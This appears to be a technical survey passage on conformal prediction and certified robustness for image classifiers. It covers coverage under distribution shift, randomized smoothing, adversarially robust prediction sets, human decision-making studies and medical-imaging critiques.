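On ImageNet-V2, coverage was within a percentage point of 81% for all six networks, even though their accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%. A more accurate network gets a stricter threshold on ordinary images, which leaves it no more room for error than a less accurate one. On the corrupted images, the transformers did better than the ResNets because their accuracy fell less.

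Averages over five levels conceal how quickly coverage collapses, as the results for single levels show.

| Network and corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrast | 80.8% | 75.3% | 62.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| DeiT-B, contrast | 85.3% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B, contrast | 85.3% | 83.8% | 80.1% | 63.7% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50, noise | 77.9% | 68.7% | 52.4% | 31.4% | 11.5% |
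| ViT-B, noise | 84.8% | 82.1% | 77.1% | 68.3% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 87.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 80.9% | 75.6% |

Even the mildest corruption lowered coverage below the target in every row. A translucent watermark reduced coverage to 65.7% for ResNet-50 and 85.5% for ViT-B.

Kasa and Taylor report that the sets generally become longer when the images change, which can warn the user. THR with ViT-B, the most accurate network, was an exception. Its sets averaged 1.19 labels on ordinary images, 1.04 on low-contrast ones and 0.95 on drawings and other renditions, where they missed the recorded label 42% of the time. This can happen because THR includes only labels whose probability reaches a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.12 and an unsure network spreads its probability evenly over 20 labels, each gets 0.05 and the set is empty.

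APS does the opposite. With a threshold of 0.90, it would include about 18 of those 20 labels. Under contrast changes, it kept 91.3% coverage with ViT-B, but the average set grew from 4.6 to 82.5 labels. This protection depends on the network becoming less confident, which no theorem ensures. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 was often confidently wrong, and APS covered only 20.3% of the images, with 16 labels per set.

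RAPS fell between the two for the transformers. With ViT-B, it covered 79.4% of the low-contrast images using 3.2 labels on average. Its results for the ResNets are less reliable because the published figures are inconsistent. For ResNet-50 under noise, average coverage is 49% in the summary, but the values for the five noise levels average 64%.

### Reweighting the calibration images

A user without labels for the new images can sometimes still correct the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the mix of images changes, but that an image of a given appearance has the same label probabilities as before. Each calibration image x then gets the weight

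w(x) = (density of x among new images) / (density of x among calibration images).

The method sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order until the sum reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new image's weight. The score at that point is the threshold. In the ordinary proof, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the new one, whereas here each image's chance is proportional to its weight. The rest of the ranking argument is unchanged.

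Suppose a street camera's calibration set has 900 daytime images and 100 night-time ones, but the camera will now take 90% of its pictures at night. If only the share of night-time images changes, each daytime image gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and each night-time image a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The cost is a smaller effective sample, which a common rule of thumb puts at

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 8,111 = 123 images.

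Coverage therefore varies between calibration sets about as much as if the user had only 123 images. In a test on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, Tibshirani and colleagues found that a shift in the data reduced average coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%. Using exact weights restored the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the binomial rule for PAC prediction sets to this setting. The method keeps each calibration image with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight. The remaining images follow the new distribution, so the ordinary rule applies to them. In the street camera example, b is 9, which leaves about 111 of the 1,000 images, so the rule needs a larger safety margin.

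If the weights are only estimates, the method needs an interval for each one and chooses a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights within those intervals. The intervals rely on the assumption that the densities change smoothly. The method stayed within the 10% error limit in all nine tests on ImageNet and DomainNet (a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures), while earlier methods did not. For the ImageNet tests, Park and colleagues also used unlabelled examples to adapt the network to the altered images.

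For photographs, the weights are the weak point of all these methods. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the density ratio must be known exactly or approximated well, which is hard for data as high-dimensional as images. The calibration set must also include the kinds of images found in the new data. If it contains no night-time images, no weighting can show how the network behaves at night.

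*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) assumes the reverse, that classes become more or less common while the images within each class stay the same, so its method needs only one weight per class. The method suits a clinic where rare conditions have become more common, but not one that has bought a new camera.

### How well repairs without labels work on ImageNet-C

Correia and Louizos compared several repairs using a ResNet-50, the THR score and a 90% coverage target. They used 300 labelled clean images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones, and averaged the results over all 15 corruptions. They also tested on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of animals, sorted into 182 classes, with different cameras for calibration and testing. Each cell gives coverage and average set size.

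| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 79.6% / 24 | 78.7% / 2.7 | 58.7% / 3.3 | 29.8% / 3.3 |
| Recalibrated with new labels | 90.0% / 52 | 89.8% / 11 | 89.9% / 80 | 89.7% / 339 |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3% / 26 | 84.0% / 5.3 | 71.7% / 13 | 48.2% / 29 |
| Entropy scaling | 95.2% / 80 | 96.6% / 42 | 93.7% / 119 | 86.1% / 282 |
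| Transport weights, full range | 85.2% / 38 | 92.7% / 18 | 89.4% / 72 | 74.7% / 151 |
| Transport weights, typical range | 88.2% / 46 | 94.8% / 29 | 93.5% / 123 | 84.0% / 266 |

The second row shows the limit of adjusting the threshold. At the strongest level of corruption, valid sets had to contain a third of all ImageNet labels on average, so recalibration restored the guarantee, but the sets revealed little about the image. A method that only moves the threshold can't make valid sets smaller, because it doesn't change how the network ranks the labels. A user facing corruption this strong needs a better network or clearer photographs.

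Estimated density ratios recovered only part of the lost coverage, even though Correia and Louizos made the task easier by estimating them from the network's outputs instead of the pixels. Entropy scaling, a heuristic from 2024, loosens the cut-off when the outputs for the new images are spread over many labels. It worked well until the researchers also changed how common each class was, when coverage at the strongest level fell from 86% to 31%.

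The last two rows show the new method of Correia and Louizos. The score of an unlabelled image's correct label is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the labels. This range limits how far the distribution of scores can have moved, and the method weights the calibration images to make that limit as small as possible. The "typical range" version replaces the two extremes with the scores of a random label and of a label drawn from the network's probabilities. These usually enclose the true distribution of scores, but are not guaranteed to.

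The limit applies to the coverage gap averaged over all possible targets. For a single target, such as 90%, Correia and Louizos found their bound too loose to be useful, so the coverage in the table is an experimental result, not a guarantee. They also warn that the weights can make coverage worse when the images have barely changed, and advise checking for a shift first.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on labels that the network assigns to the new images. Always trusting the network's top guess would make the prediction sets far too small, so they mix in random labels where the network is unsure. They prove lower bounds on coverage that depend on the network's loss on the original images and on how much the images in each class have changed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method reduced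 the drop in coverage but produced larger sets.

### Assuming a limit on the change

Instead of estimating the change, a user can assume that it stays within a limit and prepare for the worst case. Long and colleagues describe the limit with two numbers. A fraction ρ of the images may change in any way at all, and for the rest the score of the recorded label may move by at most η. To keep coverage at 1 − α with failure probability δ, they take the calibration score at the quantile

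1 − α + ρ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

and add η to it. With 1,000 calibration images, α = δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and η = 0.002, the quantile is 0.954. The threshold is then roughly the 955th smallest score plus 0.002.

They calibrated a ResNet-152 with the THR score on clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on corrupted ones. The table shows their results across 200 trials for the mildest level of motion blur.

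| Method | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Vacuous trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| η = 0.008 only, PAC | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| η and ρ, average guarantee | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| η and ρ, PAC | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| η and ρ, DRO | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

Raising ρ enlarged the sets less than raising η did. Raising η pushes the threshold towards 1, as in the earlier DRO test. Much of the increase from 2.5 labels to 6.8 comes from the square-root term, the same loose Hoeffding margin as before. For the same ρ, the exact binomial rule would allow 68 misses among the 1,000 calibration images instead of about 45, which would give smaller sets.

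The choice of ρ and η is a bigger problem. Long and colleagues picked values at which the average version reached 90% coverage at the mildest level of corruption. Anyone who chooses them this way needs labelled corrupted images, and could use those to recalibrate instead. Without such labels, the limit is a guess, and the guarantee depends on how accurate it is.

The same values failed at higher levels. Under noise, ordinary coverage fell from 87% at the first level to 50% at the fifth, but ρ must stay below α, which is 10% here. (Kasa and Taylor measured 81% and 21% for a ResNet-152 at the same levels, so the two tests probably used different trained weights.) A fixed allowance can therefore protect against small changes of a known size, but not against every condition in which a camera might be used.

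### Small worst-case changes to the pixels

An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody notices and still make the network misclassify it. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gives no protection, because the attacker looks for the worst possible change. Randomized smoothing can prove that no change below a certain size will succeed.

The method adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "fox squirrel". Measure the size r of an alteration by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The share of votes for "fox squirrel" after the alteration is then at least

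Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. If r is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the original and of the altered photograph overlap so much that no classifier could treat the two groups very differently. "Fox squirrel" keeps its majority as long as r is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

which is called the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

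The probability p is unknown, so one estimates it by counting votes and uses the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval. Certifying a large radius therefore takes many noisy copies. The table shows the best possible case, in which every noisy copy gets the same label, with σ = 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.1%.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
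| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

The network must run once on each copy, so increasing the radius from 0.38 to 0.95 takes a thousand times as much computation. More noise also increases the radius for a given p. But it hides detail, so the network makes more mistakes even when nobody attacks it.

These radii are tiny compared with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.1 is a change of size 39. A certificate for a radius of 0.5 therefore does not cover fog or poor exposure.

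The same formula gives certified confidence scores. If the softmax output for "fox squirrel" averages 0.95 over the noisy copies, a change half the size of σ can't push the average below Φ(1.645 − 0.5) = 0.87. This limits how much the score can move but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right 87% of the time, since the original 0.95 may have been too high.

### Prediction sets that withstand an attack

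Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, trace the combination of smoothing and conformal prediction to a method from 2022. It averages each label's score over noisy copies and calibrates the threshold τ on unaltered images as usual. For new images it then uses the looser threshold

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + r/σ).

If the recorded label's average score was at or below τ before an attack of size up to r, it is still at or below the looser threshold afterwards. Coverage therefore stays at 90% or more.

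Protecting the guarantee against attacks makes the sets larger. Suppose τ is 0.88, so a label needs an average softmax output of at least 0.12, and the squirrel photograph's average outputs equal the outputs in the earlier example. Without protection, the set is "fox squirrel, marmot". Protection against attacks half the size of σ raises the threshold to 0.953 and lowers the required output to 0.047, which adds "weasel" and "hare". For attacks as large as σ, the required output falls to 0.015.

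Sampling makes the sets larger still, because the method must allow for error in every estimated average. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that on ImageNet, the union bound over the classes loosens the intervals and enlarges the sets. Its own method records only whether each noisy copy's score passes a fixed cut-off, and it needs just one certificate for the whole procedure. For sets of the same size, it could protect against considerably larger attacks.

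*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the sampling to one noisy copy per image. It applies the smoothing formula to the coverage itself, not to the scores of each image. To keep 90% coverage under attacks of half the size of σ, one calibrates on noisy images with a target of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5) = 96.3%.

For attacks as large as σ, the target is 98.9%. The number of extra labels then depends on how long the prediction sets become when they must meet a stricter target on noisy photographs. Even before the target was raised, attacks reduced coverage less with added noise than they did with ordinary conformal prediction.

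Qian and Xing use a method that needs less computation: they attack the calibration images too. If the calibration attack is as strong as the attack on the test images, the two sets of images are roughly comparable again. If it is stronger, the prediction sets grow and coverage rises. When the strength of the test attack is unknown, they aim to keep coverage within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a 90% target. A stronger calibration attack shifts the range of attacks for which coverage stays in the band, but doesn't widen it. The analysis is an approximation for weak attacks, and the experiments used a simple one-step attack, so a more sophisticated attack might reduce coverage further, whereas the smoothing guarantee holds for every attack up to the chosen size.

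### One photograph or a whole population

A certified radius guarantees that the classifier's answer for a given image stays the same under any alteration smaller than that radius. This guarantee doesn't depend on exchangeability, so it holds for a foggy picture or a drawing as well as for an ordinary photograph. But the certified answer can still be wrong, because smoothing will certify "marmot" for a picture of a fox squirrel if the network gives that label to nearly every noisy copy.

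A coverage guarantee applies to a population of images, so any individual prediction set can be wrong. Robust prediction sets extend the guarantee to attacked images. For at least 90% of images from the calibration source, on average over calibration sets, the prediction set still contains the recorded label after the worst alteration of size r. The images must still come from that source before the attacker alters them. If the clinic's new camera has already reduced coverage to 80%, allowing for small attacks doesn't restore the 90% guarantee.

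## Do the guarantees help the people and systems that use them?

Programs and people use guaranteed intervals and prediction sets to decide, for example, whether to skip a calculation, when to stop a robot or which diagnosis to choose. The guarantee requires held-out images, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to better outcomes than an ordinary estimate. Few experiments have compared the two, and in most of those that did, the ordinary estimate worked about as well.

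### A faster network with a limit on added errors

Park and colleagues also used their accuracy intervals, described earlier, to speed up a ResNet101 on ImageNet. They added an early exit a quarter of the way through the network. If the exit's confidence in its label reaches a threshold, the network skips the remaining layers. A lower threshold saves more computation but allows more errors. They allowed the error rate to rise at most 2 percentage points above the full network's, with a failure probability of 0.1%.

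Only images that leave early with a different label from the full network's can change the error rate. Counting only those images,

added error = (share with a wrong early label) − (share with a wrong label from the full network),

where both are shares of all images. The method uses 20,000 calibration images to count how often the early label differs, and how often each of the two labels is wrong when it does. It puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around each of these three rates and combines the least favourable ends into an upper limit on the added error. It then picks the lowest threshold that keeps this limit within 2 points.

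Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 images exit the network early with a different label from the one the full network would give. The early label is wrong on 750 of these images, and the full network's label is wrong on 450. The observed added error is therefore 300 in 20,000, or 1.5 percentage points, but the upper limit on the added error is about 2.7 points, so the threshold for exiting early has to be stricter.

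The table shows the results on 10,000 test images. The two softmax rules required a confidence of about 76%, the accuracy the combined network had to reach. Histogram binning used the observed rates without intervals.

| Rule for leaving early | Top-1 error | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Never (full network) | 22.32% | 7.83 |
| Softmax confidence | 22.34% | 6.60 |
| Temperature-scaled confidence | 22.22% | 6.83 |
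| Histogram binning | 24.54% | 4.62 |
| Guaranteed limit | 23.26% | 5.33 |

The guaranteed rule cut computation by 32% and GPU running time by more than half, but added 0.94 points of error. Histogram binning saved more but exceeded the 24.32% limit.

It exceeded the limit by only 22 images in 10,000, which could be chance. But a rule with no margin should exceed the limit for about half of all calibration sets. When Park and colleagues varied the limit, the rules without a guarantee often exceeded it, while the guaranteed rule never did. A user could probably have got a similar result by aiming for 1 point of added error with histogram binning, but would have had to guess how large a margin to leave.

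Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof, this one doesn't fully account for the search over many thresholds. Starting from the strictest threshold and stopping the first time the limit fails would fix this.

### A robot that stops when it is unsure

Park and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that moves through furnished rooms using camera images. A network predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, and the robot brakes when the predicted risk reaches a threshold. They wanted at most 10% of runs to end in a collision, and allowed a 1% chance that this guarantee would fail. To choose the threshold, they computed upper bounds on how often runs become unsafe without braking and how often the network misses the first unsafe moment. Multiplying these two bounds gives an upper bound on the collision rate.

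The guaranteed threshold met the target, but the robot reached its goal less often. Without braking, only about 30% of runs were safe. With braking, the robot could reach the goal in the other 70% only if the network missed the danger. The limit allows this in at most 10% of all runs, so no more than about 40% of runs could be completed. Histogram binning gave similar safety and completion rates. In this test, the interval added no measurable benefit beyond a proof, which covers only the simulator.

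### People with prediction sets

Someone has to choose a label from a prediction set. An early study, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), showed 18 CIFAR-100 images to 30 people. Half of them saw the network's top label, and half saw a RAPS set with a 90% coverage target. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, although people who saw sets trusted the model more. With 15 people per group, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

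Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a larger randomised trial and registered their analysis in advance. The image task used ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from awkward angles. Participants saw each picture for 0.22 seconds and chose one of 20 labels. One group of 50 had no help, another saw the network's top three labels, and a third saw a RAPS set. The researchers matched coverage at about 94% to 95% for both kinds of help, but the RAPS sets averaged only 1.68 labels.

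People given RAPS sets were 0.8 standard deviations more accurate than people given no help, and 0.5 more accurate than people given lists of three labels. The standard deviation here measures how much participants differ. The three-label lists improved accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations over no help, which could be chance. In two text tasks, people were more accurate with the sets than with the three-label lists, by 0.4 standard deviations on emotions and 0.7 on names.

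The coverage guarantee can't explain why the sets helped more than three labels did, because both had about the same coverage and participants were told what it was. The sets must have helped more because they were shorter and their length showed how uncertain the network's prediction was. People gained most when the set held a single label. In the emotion task, lengthening the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 labels lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%, though a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

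No group saw only the network's top label, so the trial can't show whether sets are better than a single guess. In both text tasks, the network alone was more accurate than people with its help. On ObjectNet, people did better than the network even without help. But for objects the network recognised poorly, such as batteries and blankets, people shown sets tended to do worse than people without them.

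### Long sets and corrupted images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet photographs each, choosing from all 1,000 classes. One group of 150 got no help. The other three groups, also of 150, saw either the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a RAPS prediction set with a 95% coverage target. The top-one and top-ten displays also showed softmax scores. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs had strong blur, snow or frost added.

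Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. The differences were larger for some kinds of image. In the table, a photograph is "hard" if the network gave its recorded label a low probability, and a dash marks a value that the paper plots but does not state.

| Photographs | Average set size | No help | Top label | Top ten | RAPS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
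| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy photographs the sets were no better than the simpler displays and sometimes worse, since people had to read through labels they didn't need. On hard ordinary photographs, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8.0 labels to 51.5. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the photographs, because the network gives harder photographs longer sets.

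The sets had their clearest advantage over the other displays on hard corrupted photographs, where the guarantee no longer applied. They had grown so long that they still contained the right label for 90% of the chosen images. The top ten labels contained it for 60% of the images in the third row and 20% of those in the last. But in the last row, people did just as well without help.

These sets were unusually long, with more than 30 labels for about one in ten ordinary photographs. A score that gives shorter sets might have helped people more, at least on ordinary images. Participants did not seem to notice much difference between the displays. When asked what they would pay to use their display again, they offered $1.70 for the single label, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.78 for the sets.

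### The same kind of help without a guarantee

A second trial, reported by Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, is the most direct test of the guarantee. One group saw sets with no conformal guarantee. The researchers built these sets by applying the same softmax cut-off to every image. They chose the cut-off to give a certain average set size, which they adjusted until coverage was about 90%. These are essentially THR sets without the step that makes the theorem apply.

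The trial had 600 participants, 50 for each combination of task and kind of help. In the image task, people saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose one of 20 occupations. In the other tasks, they identified occupations from written biographies and emotions from voice recordings. The table gives odds ratios compared with no help. A ratio of 1.34 means the odds of a right answer were 34% higher, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. An asterisk marks a difference from no help that is significant at the 5% level.

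| Task and group | No guarantee | Conformal, one threshold | Conformal, one threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| Photographs: middle-aged | 1.12 | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.91* | 1.46* | 1.91* |
| Biographies: men | 1.42* | 1.63* | 1.44* |
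| Recordings: women | 1.32* | 1.34* | 1.43* |
| Recordings: men | 1.30* | 1.36* | 1.12 |

The sets without a guarantee helped participants about as much as the conformal sets with a single threshold. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference, and the two kinds of set also used different scores, but the results show no sign that people benefited from the guarantee itself. This is unsurprising, because participants saw only the labels and a stated percentage, which look the same with or without a proof.

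Cresswell and colleagues designed the trial to study fairness. In the photograph task, using a separate threshold for each age group reduced the largest difference in coverage from 11.4 points to 2.6, but increased the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The groups benefited less equally, and the odds of a right answer for older people fell slightly below the odds without help, although that drop is not statistically significant. The gap between groups also widened in the other two tasks.

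They recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage. Their evidence is a correlation across nine combinations of task and kind of help, and no group in the trial received sets designed to have equal sizes. Shortening the sets for older people would also leave out the right label more often. A clinic that uses separate thresholds to protect patients with rare conditions should therefore check whether its doctors can use the longer sets.

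### Making people choose from the set

Coverage matters more when people must pick a label from the set, because a set without the right label then forces a mistake. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this restriction with 2,751 people and photographs in 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the network 84.8%. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could also answer "other", at every target coverage that gave competitive results.

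The researchers tried different coverage targets, measured how often people answered correctly with each, and kept the best one, rather than choosing a target from an acceptable error rate. With only 120 calibration images, the true coverage at a 90% target would typically be off by nearly 3 points. That matters little here because they measured the final accuracy directly. The conformal procedure was mainly a convenient way to make the prediction sets larger or smaller.

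*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) builds sets to help people classify without using conformal prediction. It adds labels one at a time according to how much they should improve a person's accuracy. In simulations based on real people's answers, these sets led to better accuracy than conformal ones.

The rule can also hurt someone who would have been right without help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) guarantees a limit on how often this happens, under assumptions about how the same person would have answered with a different set. A stricter limit on harm lowers average accuracy. This guarantee is closer to what a user wants than coverage because it concerns the person's final answer.

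### What a set leaves out

A prediction set doesn't show how likely each of its labels is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes it hard to say how anyone should use one. For example, a doctor who considers missing a melanoma 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral should refer every patient whose probability of melanoma is above 2%. Two patients with probabilities of 5% and 1% could both get the set "mole, melanoma", but only the first needs a referral. The doctor could easily decide whom to refer if she had calibrated probabilities.

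This argument favours calibrated probabilities, which are hard to obtain and harder to certify. It also assumes that the doctor has no information that the network lacks. If she has examined the patient, even a perfectly calibrated score may be worse than her own judgement, and the best answer would combine the two. A set does suit a cautious user who wants to guard against the worst diagnosis it contains. Hullman and colleagues also point out that some applied papers describe coverage as a "personalized" measure, although it is an average over patients.

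The value of coverage also depends on the user's skill. Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users. One always recognises the right label when it is in the set, so 90% coverage gives 90% accuracy however large the sets are. The other picks a label from the set at random, so 90% coverage would give only 45% accuracy if every set had two labels. Plant experts with reference photographs might be close to the first user, and members of the public close to the second.

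### Objections from medicine

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* tests APS on two collections of medical images. HAM10K contains photographs of seven skin conditions, and CAMELYON17 contains microscope images of tissue, with or without tumour, from five clinics. The networks correctly classified 77.8% of the skin images and 97.6% of the tissue images. With 500 skin images and 1,000 tissue images for calibration, coverage met the target on new images from the same source.

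Coverage fell below the target on tissue images from two clinics that had supplied no training images. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from those clinics restored it, but a hospital would have to repeat this for every new source. On the skin images, coverage was above the target for harmless moles and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma, which is the reverse of what a doctor would want.

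Another objection is that many medical questions have only two answers. A set can then contain one label, the other or both, and a set with both is useless. Coverage is 90% if 80% of patients get the right single label, 10% get the wrong one and 10% get both. It is also 90% if 90% of patients get both labels and 10% get the wrong one. When the researchers grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained both kinds at high coverage targets.

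The same example shows why a one-label set has no accuracy guarantee of its own. Among patients who are given a single label, 89% get the right one in the first case and none do in the second. Some medical studies still keep only the one-label sets and present them as reliable answers. On the skin images, those answers were more accurate than average, but because of the network's confidence scores, not the conformal step.

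The paper's claim that conformal prediction offers no control over single-label answers is slightly too strong. When a single label is wrong, the prediction set has missed the true class, which can happen for at most about α of all images. If a share s of the images gets one label, the error rate among them is therefore at most roughly α/s. This limit is loose when few images get one label. With a 90% target and one image in ten getting one label, it is about 100%.

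### Better guarantees for clinical use

For single answers, the paper recommends selective classification, which directly limits the error rate among the images the classifier answers. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% failure probability, a classifier that answers 600 of them without a mistake can guarantee an error rate of at most 0.5%. If it answers only the 100 most confident, the lowest limit it can guarantee is 3%, so declining more images can weaken the guarantee. In the tissue test, the researchers needed 10,000 calibration images to certify higher accuracies.

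Doctors still have to handle the images the classifier declines to classify. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gave clinicians advice on the causes of acute respiratory failure, based on chest X-rays and patient records. Withholding uncertain advice reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. A limit on the classifier's errors doesn't limit how many diagnoses clinicians miss. For prediction sets, *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists a randomised trial with radiologists as future work.

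Calibrating separately for chosen groups, such as patients with melanoma or with dark skin, answers the objection about uneven coverage, but each group needs enough labelled images. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual theorem may encourage doctors to calibrate with too few images, because it guarantees average coverage for a calibration set of any size. The paper recommends large calibration sets and guarantees that apply to the particular calibration set being used. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* asks whether that many labelled images would be more useful for training the classifier.

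*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) takes the objections into account by guaranteeing a limit on severe errors, those that would lead to a seriously wrong clinical action. If the data can't support a guarantee, the method reports the observed rate without one. It certified a 5% limit in two of three imaging tasks but a 1% limit in none, because the datasets had too few severe cases to certify 1% even with no errors. By the formula for the smallest calibration set, certifying a 1% limit with a 5% failure probability requires about 300 severe cases without a mistake. Ten such claims that share the 5% need about 530 each. A clinic that sees 50 severe cases a year would take more than ten years to collect 530, and by then its cameras and patients would probably have changed.
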